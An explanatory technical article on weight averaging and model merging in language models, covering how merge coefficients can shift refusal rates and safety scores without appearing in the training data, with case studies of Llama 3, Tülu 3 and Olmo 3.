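# Checkpoint averaging and model merging as undisclosed influences on a language model's values

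## How averaging weights works, and why it can change behaviour

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's behaviour. In the simplest case, a developer takes two versions of the same language model and averages each weight in the first with the weight in the same position in the second. The result is a single model, no larger or slower than either version. Many developers now finish their language models this way, and most choose the versions and their proportions by scores on tests of ability, such as mathematics or programming. But the merged model can differ from every version that went into it in how often it refuses requests, flatters users or admits doubt. Stable tendencies like these are dispositions, the part of a model's values that experiments can measure.

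### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A large language model has billions of weights, which start as random numbers. Pretraining adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are as it predicts the next word in a huge body of text. After pretraining, the model can continue a text, but it is not yet an assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually in more than one stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to give answers that a judge prefers. The judge may be a person or a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. Some developers use reinforcement learning for this stage, and others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Much of what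 a user would call the model's character takes shape during post-training, including what it declines to do and how it describes itself.

During training, developers save checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment. They also repeat stages with different settings, different data or a different random seed (the number that determines the order of the examples and other chance elements of a run). A project therefore ends with many candidate models. Developers used to test them all, keep the best and discard the rest. Averaging instead combines the weights of several models, which are called the parents of the average.

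### Four operations and their formulas

θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, θ₀ for the weights at the start of a stage of training, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the weights of the parent models. Each formula applies to every weight separately.

Checkpoint averaging takes its parents from a single training run:

θ(average) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

The modern form of weight averaging goes back to *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), which reported better performance on unseen data with almost no extra computation. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also describes a running version, the exponential moving average. After each training step, the program multiplies the old average by a number close to 1 and adds a small share of the current weights, so recent weights count most.

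A model soup uses the same formula, but its parents come from separate runs that began at the same θ₀ and differed in seed, settings or data. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds. A uniform soup averages every available model. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model and tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average does no worse on held-out data. With 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, the best single version classified 80.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.0% for the uniform soup and 81.0% for the greedy soup.

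The third operation merges specialists, for example one model trained on mathematics and another on code. It is easiest to state with task vectors, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. The merged model is the starting model plus a portion of each change:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

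The numbers λ are the merge coefficients. If they add up to 1, θ₀ cancels out and the merged model is a weighted average of the parents. If they add up to more than 1, the merged model lies further from θ₀ than a weighted average with the same proportions would. For example, coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6 move the model in the same direction from θ₀ as an equal average of two parents, but 20% further.

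The fourth operation needs only one trained model, which it moves part of the way back towards its starting point:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The formula gives the trained model at α = 1 and the model before that training at α = 0. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method for image models and noted that a developer can try another α without retraining. The same formula describes scaling a task vector by α, where a negative α pushes the model away from what the training taught.

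Ilharco and colleagues used a negative coefficient to change a disposition on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency, while a random vector of the same size changed nothing. However, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively in the newer Llama-2-7B, because the toxic task vector shared components with the vectors of unrelated tasks. Subtracting it therefore damaged other abilities too.

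Three refinements appear often in published merges:

- SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. *SimMerge* (2026) explains that this keeps the overall size of the weights comparable, where a straight average tends to shrink them.
- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, discards the small changes in each task vector and, for each weight, picks the direction (up or down) with the larger total change. It then averages only the changes that go in that direction.
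- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets a random fraction p of each model's fine-tuning changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, before any of the other methods combines the models.

### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of each of several image networks from identical random weights, changing only chance elements such as the order of the examples. They measured the error of thirty mixtures spaced evenly along the straight line between the finished copies. For all but the smallest network, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing. This rise in error disappeared when the two copies shared an early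 part of their training before they separated. The first 3% of training was enough for a small network, and a larger one needed about 20%. Two models have linear mode connectivity when there is no such rise in error along the line between them.

Pretraining supplies this kind of shared early part. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained pairs of image models and found no barrier between two that started from the same pretrained weights. They did find one between models that started from random weights, even when those weights were the same. Researchers usually picture the loss as height in a landscape. Models that start from one pretrained model normally end up in the same wide basin, and the loss stays low along the line between them.

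Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) show the same contrast in language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. When they averaged the weights of two small models pretrained separately from scratch, the result scored 35.4% on three multiple-choice tests. An average of four scored 34.7%, close to guessing. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, which combine the models' predictions rather than their weights, scored 60.4% with two members and 62.5% with four. Kim and colleagues also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text in eight separate runs. The average of the eight resulting models scored 41.3% on mathematics tests, slightly above the corresponding ensemble's 40.6%.

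Part of the explanation is that the internal units of a network have no natural order. Swapping two units along with all their connections rearranges the list of weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will generally use units in different positions for the same job, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. A common pretrained start, as Song and Zheng put it, anchors each unit to a role, so that a unit in a given position does roughly the same job in every model trained from that start.

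The other part is distance. Song and Zheng give a bound for an equal mix of two parents:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (K/8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the parents' weights and K is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. If the parents are close together, their average can therefore be only slightly worse. Fine-tuning usually keeps them close. Yu and colleagues found that SFT typically changes a single weight by no more than 0.002, while further pretraining can change it by about 0.03.

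The one-basin picture has exceptions. Wortsman and colleagues warn that a high learning rate (large training steps) can carry a model into another basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text models fine-tuned from the same starting point may settle in a few different basins, and that models in different basins can generalise differently to unfamiliar examples. This matters for dispositions because two models trained on the same data may behave alike in all the developer's tests but differently in untested situations. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) is otherwise hopeful about merging large models, but says that their size does not guarantee that arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints can be merged safely.

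Low loss also doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because loss is averaged over many examples. A change in how the model answers one narrow class of requests may hardly affect that average. So even if the loss stays low all the way between the original models, the merged model can still refuse different requests than they do.

### Two small examples

Suppose a model computes a score for each request and refuses if the score is positive. For one borderline request, parent A scores +2 and refuses, while parent B scores −4 and complies. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a merged model's score is the weighted average of its parents' scores. With 60% of A and 40% of B, the score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, and the merged model complies. With 70% of A and 30% of B, it is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.2, and the merged model refuses. The score changes smoothly as A's share increases, but the model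 switches abruptly from complying to refusing when that share passes two thirds.

Even over many requests, a merged model's refusal rate need not fall between the rates of its parents. Suppose a positive score means the model refuses, and there are two requests. Parent A scores +3 on the first and −1 on the second, and parent B scores −1 on the first and +3 on the second, so each parent refuses one of the two. An equal mix scores +1 on both and refuses both. The refusal rate is 50% in each parent and 100% in the merged model, although each of its scores is exactly halfway between the parents' scores.

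The second example drops the assumption that scores mix in proportion. Networks pass signals through many layers, so weights in one layer multiply the effect of weights in another. Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two weights, which are (1, 1) in the starting model, giving a product of 1. Training moves one parent to (3, −1) and the other to (−1, 3). Both products are −3, so both parents have learned the same new behaviour through different weight changes. Their average is (1, 1), which is the starting model again, so the merged model loses the behaviour that both parents learned.

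The two task vectors here are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and they cancel exactly. Yadav and colleagues describe a milder form of this in real networks, where parents often change the same weight in opposite directions. They found such conflicts between as few as two models, even when both were trained on the same task, and found more as the number of parents grew. These conflicts can greatly reduce performance. For T5-large, an older text model, the separate specialists scored an average of 88.8% on their own tasks, while a plain average of their weights scored 59.6% and a TIES merge scored 74.4%.

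The product example also fits the bound given earlier if we replace the loss with the behaviour. The squared distance between the parents is 32 and the curvature limit K is 1, so the bound allows a gap of up to 32/8 = 4 between the average and the mean of the parents. The actual gap, from −3 to 1, is 4. If training had moved the parents only half as far, to (2, 0) and (0, 2), the gap would be 1. The gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the parents, which is a good reason to worry less about neighbouring checkpoints than about specialists.

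### What the training data leave open

Both examples show a limit on what an outsider can learn from a model's training data. Because the datasets shaped the parents, a careful reader of them might predict that A would refuse the borderline request and B would comply. But no dataset contains the 0.6 or the 0.7. Two developers with the same data, training code and parents could release models that answer the request differently, and an outsider could not predict the difference from the data.

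Developers choose the coefficients separately from the training data. As *LLMTailor* (2026) describes, a user of MergeKit, a popular merging tool, picks a method and writes a short text file that lists the source models and the layers to take from each. The program then loads the weight files, matches the parts by name and combines them, without any training or training examples. A complete merge recipe would fit on a page and include the parent models, the coefficients, the method and the test the developer used to choose the result. A developer can publish every training example without publishing any of this information.

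### The view that averaging only reduces noise

There is a reasonable case that averaging weights matters little in practice. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked language models of up to 13 billion parameters through pretraining and found that test scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next. Individual questions went from right to wrong and back again, often until late in training. This suggests that a single checkpoint's answers depend partly on when it happened to be saved. Averaging two to twenty neighbouring checkpoints gave steadier answers. Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score went from 0.477 to about 0.48 and varied less.

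Nishida and colleagues also explain why the averaged model should score close to its parents' mean. Near the average, any smooth score is nearly linear in the weights, and the parents' deviations from the average add up to zero, so their effects on the score nearly cancel. They apply this argument to test results, but it should hold just as well for the probability of refusing a given request. If so, averaging removes the quirks of particular checkpoints and leaves a disposition that reflects what the model learned from the data better than any one parent does.

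For neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, this is probably close to the truth. But the argument depends on the parents being close together, and it weakens across the four operations because soups combine separate runs, and specialists have trained on different data with different aims. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports merges of over 2,400 pairs drawn from 70 image models with the same starting point. The merging method gave less weight to changes on which the two parents disagreed. Results varied greatly between pairs. A substantial fraction of the merges did worse than the better parent on both the original test and altered versions of it, and the gains came mainly from pairs whose task vectors pointed in similar directions.

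When merging goes well, the averaged model can also perform well above the mean of its parents. In the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a single run scored 35.8% and the average of eight scored 41.3%. Developers make soups to get gains like this, which the straight-line argument does not predict. The scores do not show whether dispositions move as far as ability. An experiment could test that directly by keeping the parents fixed and varying only the coefficient.

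There is less reason to expect averaging to improve a model's dispositions than its accuracy. A developer who builds a greedy soup rejects any parent model that lowers accuracy, so unexpected drops in accuracy rarely reach the final model. If the developer measures only accuracy, any change in refusals or honesty in the best-scoring mixture goes into the released model too.

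## Llama 3: averaging at every stage, disclosed in a sentence

Llama 3 is a good first case because Meta published a long, detailed account of how it trained the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta averaged weights at the end of pretraining and at each stage of post-training, and the paper describes the post-training averaging in a single sentence.

### Where Meta averaged

Pretraining ended with a short phase called annealing, in which Meta lowered the learning rate steadily to zero and used more of its best data. Meta then averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the final pretrained model. It says the phase covered the last 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But it also reports batches of 16 million tokens for most of pretraining, and at that size 40 million tokens would allow only two or three updates, leaving very little to average. The 40 million figure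 may be a misprint, or Meta may have used smaller batches by then. Either way, the number of checkpoints in the average is unknown.

Post-training ran in six rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Human annotators compared answers from two different models to the same prompt, and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from the pretrained checkpoint.
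2. For each prompt, a chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. This step is called rejection sampling. The chat model was usually the best-performing checkpoint from the previous round, or the best one for a particular ability.
3. In SFT, Meta trained the pretrained model to imitate the picked answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
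4. In DPO, Meta trained the resulting model further, mainly on the newest batches of comparisons.

Meta discloses in one sentence that it averaged "models obtained from experiments using various versions of data or hyperparameters" at each reward-model, SFT or DPO stage. Hyperparameters are training settings such as the learning rate. These averages are model soups, because the averaged models came from separate runs. If Meta made one at all three stages in each of the six rounds, it made eighteen.

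### What the sentence leaves out

For the text model, Meta does not report how many models it averaged in any soup, how their data or settings differed, or what coefficients it used. It also does not name the test it used to select the models or say whether the soups outperformed the best individual models in them. The sentence disclosing the averaging cites the original work on model soups, which describes both uniform and greedy soups, but Meta does not specify which kind it made.

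Meta is much more precise elsewhere in the same account. It gives the learning rate for DPO, the weight of an extra term in the DPO loss (0.2), the number of SFT steps (8,500 to 9,000) and the make-up of the SFT data, down to the 0.11% of examples with very long inputs. Someone with Meta's data and computers could come close to repeating one of its training runs, but would have to guess how to combine the results. Meta's staff probably regarded averaging as a routine way to gain a little performance, and there is no sign that they were hiding anything.

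### How an average gets into the next round's data

As Meta describes it, SFT starts from the pretrained model in every round, so one round's weights do not pass directly into the next, but text does. Models generated most of the post-training data and also graded it. A Llama 3 checkpoint rated general English examples for accuracy, instruction following and tone. Meta kept the examples that received top marks from that checkpoint or fell in the top quarter of the reward model's scores.

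Meta does not say whether the checkpoints that generated and scored the data were averaged models. They probably were, because averaging is the last step Meta lists for each stage. If so, a disposition that arose from averaging could appear in the answers that the next round's models were trained to imitate.

Rejection sampling can quickly amplify such a disposition. Suppose an averaged model adds a needless disclaimer to 2% of its answers, and the reward model always scores answers with a disclaimer higher. At least one of 30 answers will have a disclaimer about 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰), so the share of disclaimers rises from 2% in the model's own answers to 45% in the training data after one round. If the reward model always scores answers without disclaimers higher, even a habit found in 80% of answers falls to about 0.1% (0.8³⁰), because it survives only when all 30 answers share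 it. Real reward models have weaker and more mixed preferences. Still, the example suggests that averaging reward models could affect the next round's data more than averaging chat models.

Several things work against this. Human annotators judged the comparisons, and Meta cleaned the data. In early rounds its staff noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. So unwanted habits did reach the training data, and Meta caught some that were easy to see. In programming, Meta found that training its largest model on data the model had generated itself did not help and could even make it worse, so it ran the generated programs and kept only examples that passed every test. No comparable test can show whether a refusal was justified.

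Repeated rounds therefore leave some trace of averaging in the data. A reader of the fourth round's examples might notice the disclaimers, but could not tell whether they came from the third round's data or from the way Meta mixed its models. The final round's averaged model leaves no such trace, because it was not used to generate training data for Llama 3. All of this is an inference from the design of the pipeline. In its description of post-training, Meta does not compare any averaged model with the models that went into it on tone, refusals or honesty, so the size of the effect in Llama 3 is unknown.

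### Choosing a merge by its score

Once a developer has a set of parent models, each further merge takes almost no compute. For *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) made 10,866 merged models, using nine specialist models at each model size and four merging methods. Even with equal coefficients and a single method, nine specialists allow 502 different merges of two or more models.

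A developer who makes many merges and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimizing the model for that score, even though no training takes place. This also selects for dispositions that tend to accompany high scores. For example, many benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so choosing merges by score may favour those that guess more readily.

If a disposition is unrelated to the score, the search leaves it to chance. That probably matters most when there are few parents. Wang and colleagues found that the loss varied less between merges as the number of specialists grew, and dispositions may well follow the same pattern.

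This kind of optimization also leaves fewer records than training, which has a dataset, a loss and settings that a developer can publish. A search over merges leaves only the chosen model. Unless someone records the rejected candidates and the test used to compare them, nobody can find out later how extensively the developer searched or what they were selecting for.

### A search described in full

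*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Meta, gives a much fuller account of how they choose a soup. Their method needs a benchmark with several categories, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software functions.

The method first measures how strongly scores in different categories correlate across many models. Scores in the categories with several turns of conversation correlate at 0.96 to 0.98, so a model that does well in one usually does well in the others. But the correlation between the basic multi-turn category and a category of real users' requests is only 0.07, so a single model is less likely to be the best at both. For each weakly correlated category, the method picks the highest-scoring model as the specialist. It then tries equal shares and every set of coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps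 of 0.1, that adds up to 1, and keeps the mixture with the best mean score over all categories.

With three parents, this search covers 36 mixtures besides the equal one. If the 36 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. A disposition that had a correlation of 0.5 with the score would then shift by about one standard deviation, even if no one intended it. Neighbouring mixtures resemble each other, so the actual selection effect is weaker.

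Maiti and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark and model size | Best parent | Equal average of all candidates | Chosen soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 70 billion weights | 78.6% | 68.3% | 80.7% |
| Function calling, 8 billion | 72.4% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| Multilingual school mathematics, 7 billion | 50.9% | 47.0% | 51.7% |
| Very long documents, 70 billion | 27.4% | 27.4% | 28.0% |

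The coefficients were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the larger function-calling soup, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the smaller one. The long-document test is the closest to what Meta did with Llama 3, because its five candidate models had the Llama 3 architecture and were trained on variations of the same data. It also showed the smallest gain. The scores may be slightly inflated, because these benchmarks have no separate validation questions and the researchers chose the soups using the same scores they report. They checked the function-calling soups on three other tests of ability and found no significant decline.

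A soup can also complete tasks that none of its parents can. The soup completed 32 of the 380 function-calling tasks that all three of the larger parents failed, but it failed about 3% of the tasks that each parent had completed.

Maiti and colleagues did not report tests of refusals, flattery or social bias. Their closest test of honesty was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. The three smaller parents scored between 53.3% and 54.2%, and the soup scored 54.3%, which is weak evidence that honesty was unchanged. A TIES merge of the same parents scored 55.0% on TruthfulQA but only 8.5% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning where guessing would give roughly 10%. If a model can lose that much ability and still do well on TruthfulQA, then TruthfulQA is probably a poor measure of how honest an assistant is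 in use.

One category of the function-calling benchmark comes closer to measuring a disposition. It tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits the request. The parent with the 0.7 share correctly refrained in 62.7% of cases. The soup did so in 77.8%, considerably more than the 69.5% average of the three parents weighted by their shares. Here the category counted towards the mean score, so the search selected for the improvement.

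Maiti and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a souped model disclose the procedure, describe it in detail, and test the model for safety and bias. They also advise against mixing aligned models with unaligned or uncensored ones. Meta disclosed the averaging in Llama 3 but did not describe it in the detail they recommend.

### Meta's later open models

Meta has since disclosed more about merging in at least one small model. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, describe a model with a billion weights that Meta designed for phones and other devices. Near the end of pretraining, they made several copies of the model and trained each on a different subject for 500 steps, or 60 million tokens. They then combined the copies with a separate coefficient for each subject:

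θ(merged) = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ) / n

The merged model outperformed the individual specialists in most cases. Huber and colleagues found that the method worked only late in pretraining and only when the copies were still close to their starting point, which is consistent with how distance affects averaging in general. They trained the model as an assistant after the merge, so any effect of the merge coefficients on its dispositions was probably less direct than in Llama 3.

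Meta has disclosed less about its largest open model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. In August 2026 Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), and in October it released Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety post-training and promises a full evaluation report. It does not mention averaging or merging, which leaves open whether Meta used either.

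Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that many observers suspected the open model was a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, damaged by safety training. Lambert thought a safety-trained version of 1.2 much more likely. Meta's PyTorch team supports this in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), adding that the open model has the same base model as 1.3. This does not settle how Meta made the final weights. The announcement is compatible with Meta having released the safety-trained model as it was, or having blended it with the earlier version to recover some ability.

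Meta does test the behaviour of finished models. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the original Muse Spark, describes evaluations of catastrophic risks, content safety and the model's broader "behavioral profile". Tests like these can detect a change in whatever they measure, whether or not a merge caused it, but they cannot show which step was responsible or whether another mixture with the same benchmark score would have behaved better.

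## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: what open pipelines record about merging

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes far more about its language models than Meta does. It releases training data, code and many intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. Its reports therefore give a good idea of how much even a very open developer records about merging.

Ai2 made Tülu 3, released in 2024, by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes trying model soups at the SFT stage. The best soups did about as well as the best single runs, so Ai2 released the single runs.

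### Same data, different models

Lambert and colleagues made the models for the soups by repeating SFT from the same pretrained weights on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then averaged each run's scores on twelve tests covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following, chat and safety.

| Run | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 (the default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
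| Seed 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Seed 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Seed 789 | 59.8 | – |
| Seed 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Best soup | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

Some of this variation is noise in the tests. For the later *Olmo 3* project, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models through each of their tests three times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.16 points on a trivia test to 1.48 on a hard science test. If the errors on different tests are independent, an average over all 14 tests has a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, and five equally good models would typically differ by about 0.4 points from best to worst. The five smaller Tülu runs differed by only 0.3, so they may not differ in overall ability. This comparison is rough because the two projects used somewhat different tests and settings, but noise of that size cannot explain the 2.6-point gap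 between the worst and best of the larger runs.

The 2.6-point gap between seeds at 70 billion weights is also large compared with the effects of changing the data at 8 billion. Lambert and colleagues retrained the smaller model four times, each time leaving out one part of its SFT data, and the average fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The largest fall came from removing all the safety data.

Ai2 therefore had to choose among models trained on identical examples. It released seed 123 at the smaller size and seed 456 at the larger. If it had run only its default seed, users of the larger model would have received a model that scored 0.8 points lower, even though the published dataset would have been the same.

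The larger soup combined the best of the three runs with the worst. The two parents average 71.3, but the soup scored 72.5, only slightly less than the better parent. Lambert and colleagues report only the best soup at each size. Three runs can be combined into four different equally weighted soups and five runs into 26, and it is unclear how many of these they tried.

### What the average score leaves out

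Lambert and colleagues do not break down the seed results by test. They give safety scores only for the released runs, 93.1 for the smaller and 94.4 for the larger. Since safety is one of twelve scores, a six-point drop in safety alone would lower the average by only half a point. Two seeds with the same average could therefore differ noticeably in how often they refuse dangerous or harmless requests.

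The experiments with the data suggest that the average is a poor guide to safety in any case:

| SFT data for the smaller model | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60.1 | 93.1 |
| Without real users' conversations | 58.9 | 95.2 |
| Without synthetic persona-based tasks | 58.6 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 74.7 |

Excluding the last row, the model with the highest average had the lowest safety score. The safety differences among these models are small, and some may be noise, but they give no reason to think that choosing a seed or a soup by its average would also pick the safest one. The large safety drop in the last row would be hard to miss if anyone looked at the safety score separately, but it lowered the average by only 2.1 points.

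After SFT, Ai2 trained the model with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The pipeline diagram in Lambert and colleagues' report shows no merge at either stage. Tülu 3 probably still contains averaged weights, because Ai2 built it on Llama 3 and Meta averaged checkpoints at the end of Llama 3's pretraining. Ai2 documented its own work in detail, but it started from weights that Meta had only partly documented.

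### Olmo 3: two training runs become one base model

Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 itself, so its records go back to the start of training. The two models have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. After the main part of pretraining, Ai2 trained each model on 100 billion tokens of selected data in a shorter stage called midtraining. The data included mathematics, code, and questions with answers, along with examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning of the kind developers normally save for post-training.

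For the larger model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel with different seeds and merged the results. Ettinger and colleagues publish scores for both parents and for the merge:

| Group of tests | Run 1 | Run 2 | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Programming | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
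| Short written answers | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

The merge beat both parents in every group, by roughly a point in science and technology and by more in mathematics. In their discussion, Ettinger and colleagues put the mathematics gain at 2.9 points over the first run and 1.6 over the second, but their table implies 4.3 over the second, so one of the two figures for the second run must be wrong. Tülu 3's soups had failed to produce this kind of gain, and it led Ai2 to use the merge as its midtrained model.

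The gain is substantial by the project's standards. In an earlier test, adding the instruction and reasoning examples to the midtraining data raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Merging gave about half as much again over the better run in the table, and it required a second training run but no new data.

Merging did not help the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in initial experiments, so it comes from a single midtraining run. Ai2's previous generation, OLMo 2, showed a similar difference between sizes. Its 7-billion model merged three midtraining runs that scored between 40.4 and 41.4 in mathematics, and the merge scored 41.7. Its 32-billion model merged four runs that scored between 51.5 and 51.9, and the merge scored 53.9. Larger models may benefit more from merging, perhaps because their separate runs make more varied errors. This is only a guess, because there are so few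 comparisons and the training recipes also differ in other ways.

### Two more merges, one of them in an appendix

The 32-billion model then went through a third stage to learn to handle longer documents. This time Ai2 ran the stage once and merged the last three checkpoints, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921. Ettinger and colleagues describe this as a follow-up to the successful midtraining merge. They report scores for the final base model but not for the three checkpoints, so readers can't tell whether this merge helped. The stage as a whole lowered the mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4, a larger change than the gain from the earlier merge.

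Another merge came during post-training. Ai2 makes a Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For the SFT stage of the larger Think model, Ai2 tried four learning rates, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. It picked the best candidates by benchmark, questioned them informally to see how they behaved, and then experimented with merging. The final SFT model is a weighted average of two runs, with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005.

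In the main text, Ettinger and colleagues say only that the final "thinking SFT checkpoint" is a merge, which could refer to the 7-billion-parameter model, the 32-billion-parameter model or both. A table of training settings in the appendix shows that it refers to the 32-billion Think model, since it lists two learning rates for that model and only one for the 7-billion model. For DPO and reinforcement learning, they describe choosing individual checkpoints and mention no merges.

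The Think merge also matters for the Instruct model, because Ai2 starts Instruct SFT from the Think SFT model. Ai2 found that starting there improved the Instruct model's scores without making its answers much longer. The larger Instruct model, released as Olmo 3.1, therefore inherits three merges, one of two midtraining runs with different seeds, one of three long-document checkpoints, and one of two Think SFT models trained at different learning rates.

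The merges are publicly documented, but only in a long technical report, so someone who just downloads the model would probably not learn about them. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* names the base model, the stages of post-training and the datasets, and explains how to load earlier checkpoints by step number, but does not mention merging. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), a newsletter post by the developers announcing the models, promises full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but does not mention merging either.

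### Whether an outsider could rebuild the merges

Ai2 is much more specific than Meta about which models it merged:

| Merge | Parents | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 soup, 8 billion (unreleased) | Seeds 42 and 123 | Overall average for parents and merge |
| Tülu 3 soup, 70 billion (unreleased) | Seeds 123 and 456 | Overall average for parents and merge |
| Olmo 3 32B, midtraining | Two runs with different seeds | Ability tests for parents and merge |
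| Olmo 3 32B, long documents | Steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 of one run | Tests for the final model only |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, SFT | Learning rates 0.0001 and 0.00005 | Tests for the merge only |

The descriptions of these merges do not include coefficients. Lambert and colleagues report using linear weighted averaging in MergeKit for Tülu 3, and Ettinger and colleagues describe the Think merge in similar terms. Equal weights would be the natural choice for merging two runs with different seeds, but they are a less obvious choice for two runs with different learning rates, because the run with the higher rate has probably moved further from the base model.

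But if the parents and the merge are all public, nobody needs Ai2 to supply the coefficients. With two parents, A and B, any weight on which they differ reveals A's share:

share of A = (merged weight − B's weight) / (A's weight − B's weight)

If a weight is 0.030 in parent A, 0.010 in parent B and 0.022 in the merge, A's share is 0.012/0.020, or 60%. In a plain weighted average, every other weight gives the same share apart from rounding, so repeating the calculation also confirms that A and B are the parents. With three parents, two shares are unknown, and a computer can find them by fitting many weights at once.

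For rebuilding a merge, released checkpoints are more useful than a description of the method. Ettinger and colleagues say that Ai2 releases all the intermediate checkpoints of its base models, which should be enough to rebuild both base-model merges exactly. The Think merge should also be exactly reproducible if both learning-rate runs are available. Tülu 3 is harder to rebuild because its list of released models includes only the chosen SFT run at each size. An outsider would have to retrain the missing parents, which would take about 190 processor-hours for each run of the smaller model and 3,200 for each run of the larger one. Even with the same seed, small differences in hardware or software could lead to slightly different weights.

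An open developer may also use a single checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Near the end of training, the team held the learning rate constant for 62,590 steps and then lowered it to zero over another 11,920. Those final steps brought no clear improvement on benchmarks, so the team discarded them and chose the last checkpoint before the learning rate fell. The paper identifies this checkpoint as step 1,056,000, so readers know exactly which weights the published scores refer to.

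Droste and colleagues also list every data source, including a safety dataset that supplied about 0.06 billion of the 6,303 billion tokens in the pool for the second phase of training. They plan to release selected intermediate checkpoints. Whether outsiders can test an average of the final checkpoints depends on which ones the team selects.

### Ai2 tested safety after each stage, but not before and after merging

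Ettinger and colleagues report only tests of knowledge or ability for the midtraining parents. This is understandable, because a base model doesn't refuse requests consistently. The Think merge is a better place to look for changes in disposition. The merged SFT model scored 64.8 on Ai2's safety tests, but without safety scores for its two parents, we can't tell whether or how merging changed the score.

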